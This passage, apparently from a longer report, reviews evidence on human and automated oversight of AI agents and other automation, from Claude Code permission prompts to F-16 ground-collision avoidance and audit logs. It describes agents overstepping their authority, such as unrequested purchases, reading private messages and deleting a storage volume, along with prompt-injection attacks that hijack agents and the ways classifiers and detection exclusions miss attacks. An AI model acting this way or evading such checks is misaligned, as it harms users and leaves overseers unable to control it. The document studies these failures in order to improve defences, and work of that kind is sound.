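Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of its permission prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Such rates don't prove that people click without reading, though critics often treat them as proof. If one request in a hundred is bad, a perfect reviewer approves 99 per cent. The swapped command is much better evidence, because the right answer was known in that case.

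Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents, against 3 per cent of its individual requests. Part of the reason may be how much information they are shown. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) reports that most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, while plans and previews of edits give far more detail. A user can disagree with a plan without knowing what every command in it does.

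The 39 per cent figure shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous steps. Someone may reject a plan because it is clumsy or because they have changed their mind, and Anthropic did not test whether people would notice a dangerous step hidden in a plan.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed another 115 people. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, about a third skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, a figure the researchers suspect is too low because it is self-reported. One interviewee complained that careful approval defeats the purpose of a fast tool when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

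Their attention was selective, though, with 76.6 per cent saying they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent saying they do so when a request is unexpected. That is a sensible way to use limited attention if people can recognise the dangerous requests.

### Loosening and skipping the prompts

Many users go further and stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands in advance. Five per cent allowed any command, and another 43 per cent had rules nearly as broad, such as approving anything run through the programming language Python. The share with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

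The critics of limits predicted workarounds like these. The hospital's software lost its advantage over manual work once its limits were off for more than one action in nine, so bypassing them a quarter of the time would rule out using the software.

People have reasons to approve an agent's actions without checking them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, actions had gone through on automatic approval, which some users chose because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt did not tell the user enough, so reading it may not have helped. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

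Security teams write exclusions so that a detection rule stops raising a familiar false alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exclusions accumulate and persist. Each one may be reasonable when an analyst writes it, but together they give an attacker more ways to avoid detection by behaving like an excluded program.

Auto mode deals with part of the problem by suspending the broadest approval rules, so that commands cannot skip the classifier. The rules apply again when the user switches to another mode.

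### Experiments from outside the company

No independent group has repeated Anthropic's experiment, but two other groups have measured how often people stop requests they should stop. In both studies, people did better than 13.6 per cent, but not well enough for a critical system to depend on them.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines requests that look harmless in isolation. In its main example, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file and then ask to send that file to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are permitted, and only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

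Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, through one of four interfaces. With a conventional prompt, they approved 55 per cent of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43 per cent, and adding the user's original instruction and a full log of events cut it to 33 per cent. The fourth interface presented the same facts as the log in one statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence, and its users approved 24 per cent.

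Most of that improvement came from giving people more information. Assembling it added an estimated 7.9 points, but this further gain is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. People also took longer to decide when they had more information, with a median of 16 seconds for the conventional prompt, 39 for the log and 33 for the assembled evidence. At 33 seconds each, the company's 200 daily reviews would take under two hours, but nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests would still pass.

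*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 113 people who did not work in software supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who approved or rejected each action individually blocked 59.6 per cent of the overreaching actions.

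A second group saw only the actions that a model escalated. The model escalated all seven that it should have, but people approved 46 per cent of them. Automated detection helps little if the person making the final decision approves nearly half of what it finds.

| Study and design | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary prompts | 1 per session | 14% |
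| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 6 of 12 | 68% |
| Hossain and colleagues, assembled evidence | 6 of 12 | 76% |
| Yan, every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Yan, only escalated actions | 7 of 10 | 54% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Some of Yan's participants may have wanted the lounge pass, and 88 per cent of those who reviewed every action approved an unrequested phone call to the airport, which would do little harm. Still, the lowest rate comes from the only study in which bad requests were rare, as they normally are in practice. People who see a bad request every few minutes have a reason to keep looking, so the higher rates probably overstate how well reviewers would do in a real control room.

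Participants in Yan's study also reported a high sense of control under all three designs, including the one that blocked least. Surveying reviewers about their oversight would therefore not have shown a manager whether it worked.

### Automated checks for actions, people for plans

These results have encouraged the view that automated checks should take over most approvals of individual actions, while humans judge plans, set limits and handle exceptions. This is a middle position between supporters of human approval and critics who think it mostly reassures people.

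AWS recommends something close to this to its customers. Its *Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into tiers by impact and reversibility. The agent performs some alone, notifies a person about others and waits for approval before performing the rest. An automated review removes actions that break policy before a person sees the queue. In TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, a technology chief at the network vendor Extreme Networks argues that people should judge outcomes and whether the system stayed within its boundaries, instead of reviewing every action. AWS and Extreme Networks both sell products that this arrangement would suit.

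The strongest argument for it is that human attention runs out. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, argues that sending more actions to a tiring reviewer can make a system less safe, and that safety is highest when the reviewer sees only some of them. Suppose ten dangerous actions occur in a day and one person reviews whatever the software escalates. At Anthropic's detection rates, that person catches 17 per cent of the dangerous actions among the first 50 prompts and 5 per cent after that.

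A selective filter sends 40 prompts, which include eight of the ten. The reviewer catches 8 × 0.17, or about 1.4. A cautious filter sends 400 prompts, which include all ten, spread evenly. Now the expected catch is

$$10 \times \frac{50 \times 0.17 + 350 \times 0.05}{400} = 0.65$$

The cautious filter misses nothing, but the person reviewing what it flags catches half as much. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar result, in which targeted escalation detected about 15 per cent more than blanket review at the same false-alarm rate.

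Having people repeat the software's checks also looks like a poor use of their time. Suppose again that ten of the company's 10,000 daily actions are dangerous, and that an automated check has already reviewed all of them. In Anthropic's test, people caught six additional dangerous commands out of 1,053. At that rate, having people review every action would catch one more dangerous action about every 18 days. At eight seconds per decision, each additional catch would take about 390 hours of reviewing. Spending those hours testing the limits or studying the agent's plans would very likely prevent more harm.

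People who oversee plans and limits may not do that job well either. Yan's third group set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action, which was to allow it, forbid it or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules, so those decisions went back to the prompts. This group blocked only 40 per cent of the overreach. In the simulated day, forbidding access to private data would have stopped every unauthorised reading of it without hindering the task, but only ten of 35 people forbade it.

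These were laypeople writing broad rules in a few minutes, without knowing what situations would arise. Engineers who set limits for a hospital have more time and knowledge, and they can test their rules. But they will also be tempted to write "ask a person" wherever they cannot agree, and every such rule adds to the queue that the system was supposed to shorten.

People may also need to stay involved while the work is going on. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to describe how an agent's execution can drift from its user's goal. It divides oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time and steering, none of which is covered by approving a plan in advance.

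### Who checks the checker

If software approves most actions, people have to trust that software. Auto mode let through 11 per cent of clearly dangerous commands. In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier at first missed 12 per cent. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the miss rate fell to 7 per cent. Part of that test used attacks that Anthropic never saw, so the improvement probably wasn't limited to known attacks. Apollo had only two weeks, and attackers who study the classifier for longer may do better.

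Anthropic also publicised a test it had commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, which tried 720 times to hijack Anthropic's recent models with malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. No attempt succeeded in auto mode. But the same models without the check were hijacked in only 0.09 per cent of attempts, so the check had almost nothing left to stop, and the test shows little about how well it works. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation.

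*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, stress-tested auto mode in April 2026, before the August version. According to Yan's summary, automated permission systems missed cases in which the agent exceeded its authority when the instructions were deliberately ambiguous. A check that has to infer what the user meant is likely to be weakest when instructions are ambiguous, which is also when people would most like a second opinion.

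A related worry is that an automated checker may resemble the system it checks. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) notes that language models acting as evaluators can favour outputs like their own. An agent and a classifier from the same company might therefore miss the same problems. Software also repeats mistakes more consistently than people do. If one analyst misunderstands a type of command, a colleague on the next shift may not, but every copy of a classifier makes the same mistake until someone updates it.

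People can supervise the checker without approving each action if they test it with harmless imitations of dangerous commands. At the company with ten dangerous actions among 10,000 each day, a check that stops 89 per cent of them lets about one through daily. Someone who audits 200 random approved actions a day would come across one roughly every 45 days, and would then have to recognise it. Planting 200 imitations would expose about 22 misses in a single round. Anthropic's experiment used this method on people, and any operator could use it regularly on the software, preferably with commands written by an outsider.

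*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be saturated long before anything visibly fails. This is another reason to test this way, because an operator who waits for an incident will learn of the problem late.

### High-stakes changes

When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it also advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. In an earlier caveat quoted by the software company WorkOS, Anthropic said auto mode is "arguably a regression" compared with careful manual review of such infrastructure. Changes to critical systems are often of this kind, so under Anthropic's own advice, people should still review many of them.

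According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November auto mode was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, but the configuration for HIPAA, the American health data law, started in manual approval. A hospital using that configuration therefore starts with the kind of prompt that Anthropic's testers approved 86 per cent of the time.

The advice is consistent with the experiment only if careful review differs from answering prompts, which it plausibly does. An engineer who examines two changes a day to a system she knows, with the plan, the likely effects and a way to undo the change in front of her, has a different task from a tester facing the fiftieth command of the session. Hossain and colleagues' results support the claim that such information helps reviewers. But even with the evidence assembled, their reviewers approved about a quarter of unsafe requests,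 and they were volunteers judging invented workflows. It is reasonable to assume that experts reviewing high-stakes changes to their own systems would outperform an automated check, but none of these studies tested this.

In *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) recommend that network operators put any such change through controls that do not depend on the reviewer's alertness. Independent checks would test the change against policy and against properties the network must always keep, before a staged release like CrowdStrike's. Bilal and colleagues find fairly strong evidence for AI systems that read and diagnose, and much less for systems that alter configurations.

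An operator could narrow this gap itself with a trial on a test network. It would hide changes that once caused outages among the week's genuine proposals, then compare which changes its engineers and its automated checks each stop. The EU's duty of human oversight will eventually require many operators to keep people in this role, and they could use the trial to measure how much protection those people add.

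## Whether long use leads to sound trust or overreliance

The experiments on approval lasted a session or a simulated day, but operators work with the same automation for years. Their trust may come to match what the system can do, or they may stop checking it and lose the skill to manage without it. The best field evidence for sound trust comes from the F-16 fighter, which the US Air Force began fitting with automatic ground avoidance in 2014. The Air Force then surveyed and interviewed F-16 pilots over three years.

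### A system that acts at the last moment

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Pilots do this when they lose track of which way is up or faint from the forces in a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 fatalities to such crashes and says the system can prevent 98 per cent of them. If both figures hold, the system could prevent nearly three-quarters of F-16 deaths.

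Earlier systems only warned the pilot. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that warnings were not enough because they were prone to false alarms, an unconscious pilot can't respond to them, and a disoriented one may respond wrongly. Auto-GCAS instead takes control of the aircraft when only 1.5 seconds remain to avoid the ground by pulling up, according to Koltai, Ho and colleagues in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*. It rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and hands control back once the danger has passed.

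Pilots can switch the system off during operations, and Defence Blog reports that it also has an override. Pilots can also share control during a recovery. Popular Science describes two who fainted over a Nevada training range, came round during the automatic pull-up and helped to recover the aircraft. On Ghanem's scale this is bounded autonomy, because the system can perform only one manoeuvre, under one condition, and a person can stop it.

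The designers ranked doing no harm to the pilot or the aircraft first, not interfering with the mission second, and avoiding a collision third. A design that put collision avoidance, the system's purpose, first would take control earlier and more often, and pilots who found that intolerable would switch it off.

To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up by hand at the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety so the engineers could tell whether the pilots had pulled up sooner or later than they intended. Earlier projects used height above the ground to judge whether a recovery was premature, but this one used time. The engineers call the result a nuisance budget, which is the time between when pilots stop regarding a recovery as premature and the last moment when one would work.

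Acting late also makes the system more accurate, because it gives competent pilots time to show that they don't need help. Suppose pilots dive towards the ground 10,000 times, and in one of those dives the pilot faints. Ten seconds before impact, all the dives look much the same, and a system that took over then would be wrong 9,999 times. If all but two of the conscious pilots have pulled up by 1.5 seconds before impact, a system that waits until then acts three times and is right once, with the same sensors.

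### What raised the pilots' trust

ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides for air safety investigators, dates the system's development to at least 1983 and describes fierce resistance from pilots at first. Koltai and colleagues heard that some people in the Air Force believed such crashes "weed out the weak", which would mean that a good pilot did not need the system.

In the first study of trust, 15 experimental test pilots filled in an online survey and then gave interviews of 20 to 60 minutes. Lyons and colleagues looked for common themes in the transcripts and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots said it did not take over sooner than they would have acted themselves.

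They also trusted it because it had worked in tests, because the pull-up was the one they had learned in training, and because they could see when it was about to act. Two arrows on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move toward each other as the aircraft approaches that point. Koltai and colleagues report that pilots who thought well of the engineers trusted the system more even before they had flown with it.

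Test pilots are an unusual group. They had helped to develop the system, and some of them had presumably helped to set the threshold that they praised. The field study that followed dealt with ordinary F-16 pilots, and Lyons (2021), in *Trust Research in AFRL*, summarises its three years:

| Year | Surveyed | Interviewed | Had experienced an activation | Trust, in Lyons's description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
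| 1 | 142 | 168 | about 10% | highly variable, moderate at best |
| 2 | 100 | 131 | about 20% | moderate to high |
| 3 | 77 | 103 | about 34% | very high and universal |

In the first year, pilots knew little about the system, and early errors made them uncertain of it. Some units flew with it switched off. The survey of 142 pilots linked trust to how well they thought the system performed, how much benefit they saw in it, and what psychologists call the perfect automation schema, a person's general belief about whether automation works flawlessly. That belief is not specific to Auto-GCAS, so some of the variation in trust came from the pilots rather than the system's behavior.

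*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) analysed the first year's interviews and concluded that pilots generally trusted the system appropriately. This is compatible with Lyons's description of trust as "moderate at best", because moderate trust is a sensible response to a new system that still makes mistakes. The study also found that pilots kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. That is reasonable if the hardware was at fault, and Lyons's slides also stress technical information about what had caused the errors. However, a pilot who blamed hardware for every fault would see no reason to trust the system less.

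By the third year the errors mattered less, and pilots understood the system and had seen it work. Training now included a related function that lets pilots trigger a recovery themselves, so they could experience the manoeuvre safely. Pilots had complained of a new kind of needless activation in the second year. By the third year a fix was on its way, and in the meantime pilots could predict the problem and do something about it. Trust still rose, which suggests that pilots can tolerate some needless activations if they know when to expect them.

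Stories of rescues did a great deal to build pilots' trust. Lyons calls the rescue of a student pilot, recorded on video, the tipping point. This was probably the rescue Edwards AFB describes, in which a trainee from an allied country fainted and returned home alive. Even in the third year, about two-thirds of pilots had never experienced an activation, so most pilots must have based their trust largely on training and on what had happened to others.

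The rise in trust is good evidence, with some reservations. Lyons summarises the results in words and gives no trust scores. The samples also shrank each year, and if sceptical pilots were less willing to answer again, trust would appear to rise even if no one had changed their mind. The researchers also passed their findings to engineers, who used them to improve the system, so pilots may have grown to trust it partly because someone acted on their complaints. A hospital that buys its software from a large vendor may find that hard to replicate.

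### Lives saved and risks taken

Auto-GCAS's record of saving pilots and aircraft supports its use regardless of what pilots think of it. Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months of its introduction. AFRL credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, the F-16's manufacturer, counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft on its page *Auto GCAS*.

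These rescues show that the system works, but they are too few to show how reliably. By the method used earlier for the hospital's disconnections, 12 successes and no failures would be consistent with the system missing about 22 per cent of cases. The stronger claim of 98 per cent is based on an estimate of how many past crashes the design would have prevented.

Trusting the system may also change how pilots fly. Lyons and colleagues warned that a pilot who believed the system would always step in might fly more aggressively and treat it as a combat tool. They were particularly concerned about the arrows on the display, which show a pilot how much closer to the ground he can go. The system was designed on the assumption that pilots would fly as they did before they had it.

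Some signs suggest that this assumption is failing. Ho and colleagues found that the arrows could change how pilots fly on operations, and according to Lyons, by the third year pilots were using them for strafing (diving to fire at ground targets) in both training and operations. This could be overreliance, or it could be a sensible use of a display that helps pilots pull up in time. Comparing how low pilots dived before and after they had the arrows would help settle the question, but Lyons's summary doesn't include that comparison.

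It is possible, though, to work out how much extra risk would cancel the benefit. Suppose the system prevents a share c of the crashes that would otherwise happen, and pilots' bolder flying multiplies the number of dangerous dives by k. The system still reduces crashes as long as

$$k\,(1 - c) < 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad k < \frac{1}{1 - c}$$

If c is 98 per cent, pilots would have to get into more than 50 times as many dangerous dives for the system to do more harm than good, which is hard to imagine.

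The margin is much smaller if the system is sometimes off, as it was in some units in the first year. If pilots keep their bolder habits during the share f of flying that they do without protection, the condition becomes

$$k\,\big[f + (1 - f)(1 - c)\big] < 1$$

With f at 20 per cent, a factor of about 4.6 would be enough to cancel the benefit.

Less of such behaviour is needed to cancel the benefit of a less effective system, even when the system is always on. If the invented hospital's software stopped 60 per cent of ransomware attacks from spreading, the benefit would vanish once the hospital had two and a half times as many infections. Infections could rise that much if the hospital put off security updates because the software seemed to have the problem under control.

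### Why the hospital is not an F-16

The most important difference is that an F-16 pilot flies the aircraft and Auto-GCAS intervenes if he fails, whereas with most automation in critical systems the machine does the work and a person steps in when it fails. The pilot keeps practising the skill he would need without the system, so Bainbridge's argument about lost practice hardly applies to him. He also doesn't have to watch the system for errors while it does his job. The analyst who supervises the hospital's software does have to watch for errors, and also loses practice at the work the software does.

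The task is also unusually simple. The ground doesn't move, the laws of flight determine whether an aircraft can still clear it, and pulling up is nearly always the right response. Security software has to infer a program's purpose from its behaviour, which is harder. The hospital could copy the nuisance budget by replaying old incidents to its analysts, noting when they would have disconnected the machine, and setting the software to act slightly later. But a harmless backup tool would keep encrypting files during that delay, so it could still be mistaken for ransomware, and real ransomware would lock more files with every second.

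Auto-GCAS follows a fixed algorithm between updates, which gives pilots time to learn it. A vendor may change its detection rules every week, and AI agents are even harder to learn. An analyst's experience from January may therefore be of little use in judging the software she supervises in June.

Unlike mountains, attackers adapt to the system. If one found a way around the hospital's software, the analysts' good opinion of it would be out of date, and they could not know this until the attack succeeded.

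The results of security software are also harder to see. After a rescue there is a living pilot and sometimes a video, and few people doubt what would have happened otherwise. When the hospital's software disconnects an infected desktop early, nobody sees the attack it prevented, but everyone on the ward notices a mistake. Analysts could therefore trust good security software too little.

The pilots' experience still supports automation that stays in the background, acts only when the person has run out of time, and uses a manoeuvre that person already knows. The most similar systems would be ones like an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant. AFRL reports that the technology moved to the F-35 in 2019, but its use in another fighter is weak evidence that the result applies to other kinds of systems.

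### When reliable automation makes people look away

More laboratory evidence supports the pessimistic view. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed research on two failings. *Complacency* is monitoring automation less closely than the situation requires. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine's advice instead of checking the evidence oneself, so that people miss what the machine doesn't flag or follow its advice when it is wrong.

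*To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone* (Lehle and Kaesmayr, 2026) summarises the review as finding that experiments consistently produce both failings when the automation is highly reliable, which is when organisations most want to use it. The review attributes them to the interaction between attention, the situation and the automation, rather than to isolated slips by individuals. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not cure it.

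This suggests that experience won't solve the problem. People who use a reliable system for a long time mostly find that checking it was unnecessary. The F-16 pilots learned from years of use what the system does, but they never had to keep looking for its mistakes, so their results don't contradict the review.

However, checking less often can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes one minute and an undetected error creates 1,000 minutes of work. If the software errs once in 100 actions, each check saves 10 minutes on average and is well worth making. If the software improves until it errs once in 10,000 actions, each check saves only six seconds on average, and a sensible person would stop checking every action. Someone who counted the analyst's checks might call the sharp decline complacency, although her reliance matches the system's reliability better than before.

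A decline in checking is therefore overreliance only if it goes further than the system's reliability and the consequences of an error justify. If an undetected error wastes 100,000 minutes, as one in a critical system may, checking remains worthwhile even at the lower error rate, because each check still saves ten minutes on average. But the saving comes all at once, after thousands of checks that found nothing, and few people can stay attentive for that long.

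Lehle and Kaesmayr conclude that training, better screens and more reliable software cannot fix oversight that depends on watching. They would instead have people handle the stages of a process whose standards only people can set. In their example, analyzing interviews and other texts, people define the categories and test them with colleagues before software applies them. At the hospital, people would draw up and test the list of permitted machines, and nobody would count on an analyst to spot a bad disconnection at two in the morning.

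Their paper is conceptual and reports no data to support its claim that nothing else can work. The volunteers in Yan's study also wrote poor rules when given the chance. But moving human effort to a point where people have time to think is reasonable whichever view of complacency is right.

### Does more automation make failures worse?

Researchers also disagree about how much to automate. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments and ranked the systems by degree of automation. The stages of a task run from gathering information to carrying out actions, and the degree of automation rises as machines take over later stages and do more of the work at each stage.

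More automation improved performance while everything worked and worsened it when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The harm was clearest when systems went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The hospital's software does this when it not only describes a suspicious program but also recommends or makes disconnections.

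A trade-off of this kind does not settle whether to automate. Suppose that more automation improves routine performance by g and reduces performance during failures by d, and that failures make up a share e of the work. Automating more is better on average when

$$(1 - e)\,g > e\,d \quad\Rightarrow\quad e < \frac{g}{g + d}$$

If g is 5 and d is 45, the organisation gains if the automation fails in fewer than one in 10 cases. If a failure can destroy a plant and d is 50,000, the organisation gains only if the automation fails in fewer than about one in 10,000. The same experimental result can therefore be a reason to automate an office and a reason not to automate a reactor.

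It is unclear whether the trade-off occurs in real control rooms. Much of the laboratory research uses simplified tasks and people with limited training, whereas a nuclear crew has licences, written procedures and colleagues in the room. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested operators in realistic simulations of nuclear plant control and did not find the trade-off. They questioned whether designers of complex systems should rely on it.

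Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied the same year that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. They objected to the kind of automation it used and pointed out that it did not measure routine performance, so it could hardly show a trade-off between routine work and failures. They also thought that the operators' own ratings gave the effect some support, and that the study might have been too small to detect it.

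Experiments with licensed operators are often too small, because there are so few operators. Suppose that more automation doubled the share of crews who mishandle a failure, from 20 to 40 per cent. An experiment with ten crews in each condition would detect this less than a fifth of the time. It would need about 80 crews in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and few simulator facilities could recruit that many.

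The meta-analysis found a consistent result across many experiments, but experienced crews may not behave like the people in those experiments. The nuclear study used the right people in the right setting, but its failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. An operator planning automation for a control room would be prudent to assume that the trade-off exists, and to test how well its own crews handle automation failures before relying on them to take over.

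### Skill after exposure

Lost skill takes time to rebuild, whereas complacency can disappear as soon as an alarm sounds. Flight instructors already treat skill loss as a practical concern. Bender (2025) interviewed four instructors and seven trainee pilots at a university in the south-eastern United States. The instructors understood the risk of over-reliance and emphasised flying by hand when they taught pilots to fly on instruments. These interviews with a small convenience sample show what some instructors believe and teach, but not whether their trainees would otherwise lose the skill.

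Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) measured doctors' skill at colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The doctors used the AI for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

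Before the AI arrived, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1.5 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The doctors were experienced, and the change appeared within months.

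The study is observational, which leaves other explanations open. If the doctors used AI for the patients they considered more likely to have growths, the patients examined without it would have had fewer. A heavier workload could also have made the doctors rush every examination. Even if the AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled, for example by waiting for highlights when the AI was off. Those two problems would need quite different remedies.

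This evidence therefore applies indirectly to the hospital's security team. Doctors who look for growths perform the same visual task many times a day, while an analyst who disconnects a computer follows a short procedure that she could read from a card. Her harder skill, judging whether an alert is real, is more like the doctors'. The hospital could check whether this skill is declining by having analysts assess old alerts every few months with the software's conclusions hidden. If it started before the software was installed, it would have a baseline to compare later results against.

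### Letting people change the result

People sometimes rely too little on automation, especially after they have seen it make a mistake. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) examined a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. Participants forecast students' scores on a standardised test and could choose whether to use an imperfect algorithm's forecasts. People who could adjust those forecasts, even slightly, chose to use the algorithm considerably more often than people who had to accept them unchanged. The amount of adjustment allowed made little difference.

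The limits in these experiments applied to the people, which helped because people who can make only small changes can't do much damage to a forecast that is better than their own. The hospital could similarly let analysts shorten or lengthen a disconnection within set bounds. The F-16 study is consistent with this, since Lyons lists the pilots' ability to direct the system among the reasons they tolerated its needless activations.

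People who could adjust the algorithm were also more likely to believe that it was better than they were, although the algorithm was the same. That belief was true, so control brought their trust closer to what its performance justified. But control would presumably improve people's opinion of a bad algorithm too, so a vendor could increase both trust in poor software and use of it by adding an adjustment slider.

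Forecasting test scores has little in common with running a critical system. Participants didn't have to act within seconds, and a bad forecast cost them a little money at most. The experiments were also short, so they show how control affects the decision to start using an algorithm, but not whether people who have used one for a year still adjust its forecasts or simply accept them.

### How experienced users supervise AI agents

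Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) compares new and experienced users of Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users.

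Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, in effect from being in the loop to being on the loop. If so, experience has made them more selective supervisors who rely on the agent more but don't ignore it.

Experienced users may interrupt the agent more often without being more watchful. Those who have turned approvals off can no longer stop it by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent longer and harder tasks, in which more goes wrong. People who disliked the agent probably gave it up before they reached 750 sessions, so the experienced group contains mostly those who were happy to rely on it.

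The numbers also don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. In Anthropic's later experiment, professional testers blocked a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on. That decline happened within hours, while the change among users happened over months, so the two may have different causes. But the experiment is better evidence for judging whether reliance is sound, because it had a known right answer.

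### Trust, reliance and performance over time

Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists comes from their having measured different things:

| Main measure | Studies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Test pilots (Lyons and colleagues; Koltai and colleagues); F-16 pilots over three years (Ho and colleagues; Lyons) | Whether pilots who trust the system take more risks |
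| Reliance | Choosing an adjustable algorithm (Dietvorst and colleagues); approving and interrupting an agent (Anthropic) | Whether the system deserved that reliance in a critical setting |
| Performance | Monitoring and detection (Parasuraman and Manzey); routine work and failures (Onnasch and colleagues); nuclear simulations (Jamieson and Skraaning); colonoscopy (Budzyń and colleagues) | Whether a change in trust caused the result |

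The encouraging results are mostly about trust, while the discouraging ones are mostly about performance when the automation is absent or wrong. A pilot, doctor or analyst could trust a system exactly as much as it deserves and still do the job worse when it fails, because knowing how far to trust the system doesn't maintain their own skills.

The studies also cover different periods. The F-16 research followed a group of operators for three years but did not test what they would do if the system failed. The experiments on complacency tested failures, but usually after hours of use rather than years. The experiments with security analysts described earlier were single exercises, so they can't show how analysts change as they get used to their tools.

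A hospital could combine the measures at little expense, because its software already records when analysts release a machine or switch the function off. It would need to add a short questionnaire asking analysts how often they think the software is right, and a drill in which the software fails without warning. If after a year the analysts' estimates were close to the software's true accuracy and they handled the drill as well as they had at the start, their growing reliance would be sound. If their estimates were accurate but they handled the drill badly, the hospital should spend its money on practice, because more information about the software would not help.

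## Whether audit records justify trust

The hospital's software already logs every disconnection. That log could help a regulator or a nurse establish that a disconnection occurred, who authorised it, what evidence it was based on and why the software chose it. Each of these needs different information, so a log can establish one without establishing the others.

### What an entry can establish

Whether an action occurred is usually the easiest thing to establish. If the log records that the software disconnected the ward desktop at 2:04, the network equipment should show the desktop disconnecting at the same time.

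Authority is harder to establish, because an entry normally shows which credential the software used but not whether anyone meant the credential to cover that action. In the PocketOS case, a perfect log would have shown that the software used a valid token to delete a storage volume. The policy and the approver's name in the hospital's record help, but only if the software could do no more than the policy allowed. Bilal and colleagues make a similar point about the "agent card", a document that can list an agent's permitted tools and audit duties but does not enforce them.

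The log can show what evidence an action rested on only if it keeps the data the software received. Zhao and colleagues want such records to separate observed facts, each with a source and a time, from inferences and from the checks that could help distinguish between explanations. At the hospital, "a program rewrote 300 files in one minute" is an observation, and "the program is ransomware" is an inference. Looking up whether the program belongs to the backup vendor is a check.

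Zhao and colleagues also warn that missing logs and clock differences leave the evidence incomplete or misaligned. Suppose the encryption starts at 2:03 and the software reacts at 2:04. If the desktop's clock runs three minutes fast, its log records the encryption at 2:06, and the software appears to have acted before the attack began.

The reason for an action is the hardest thing to establish from audit records, especially when an AI agent took the action. An auditor can rerun the same version of a fixed detection rule on the stored evidence and see whether it triggers again, but a language model may respond differently the second time. The model can also explain its action, but *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) cautions that such explanations may be incomplete, composed after the fact, or unfaithful to the process that produced the action. Moosmann and colleagues found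 a similar weakness in the security analysts they tested, who were usually right but could rarely say why.

### How a hash-chained log works

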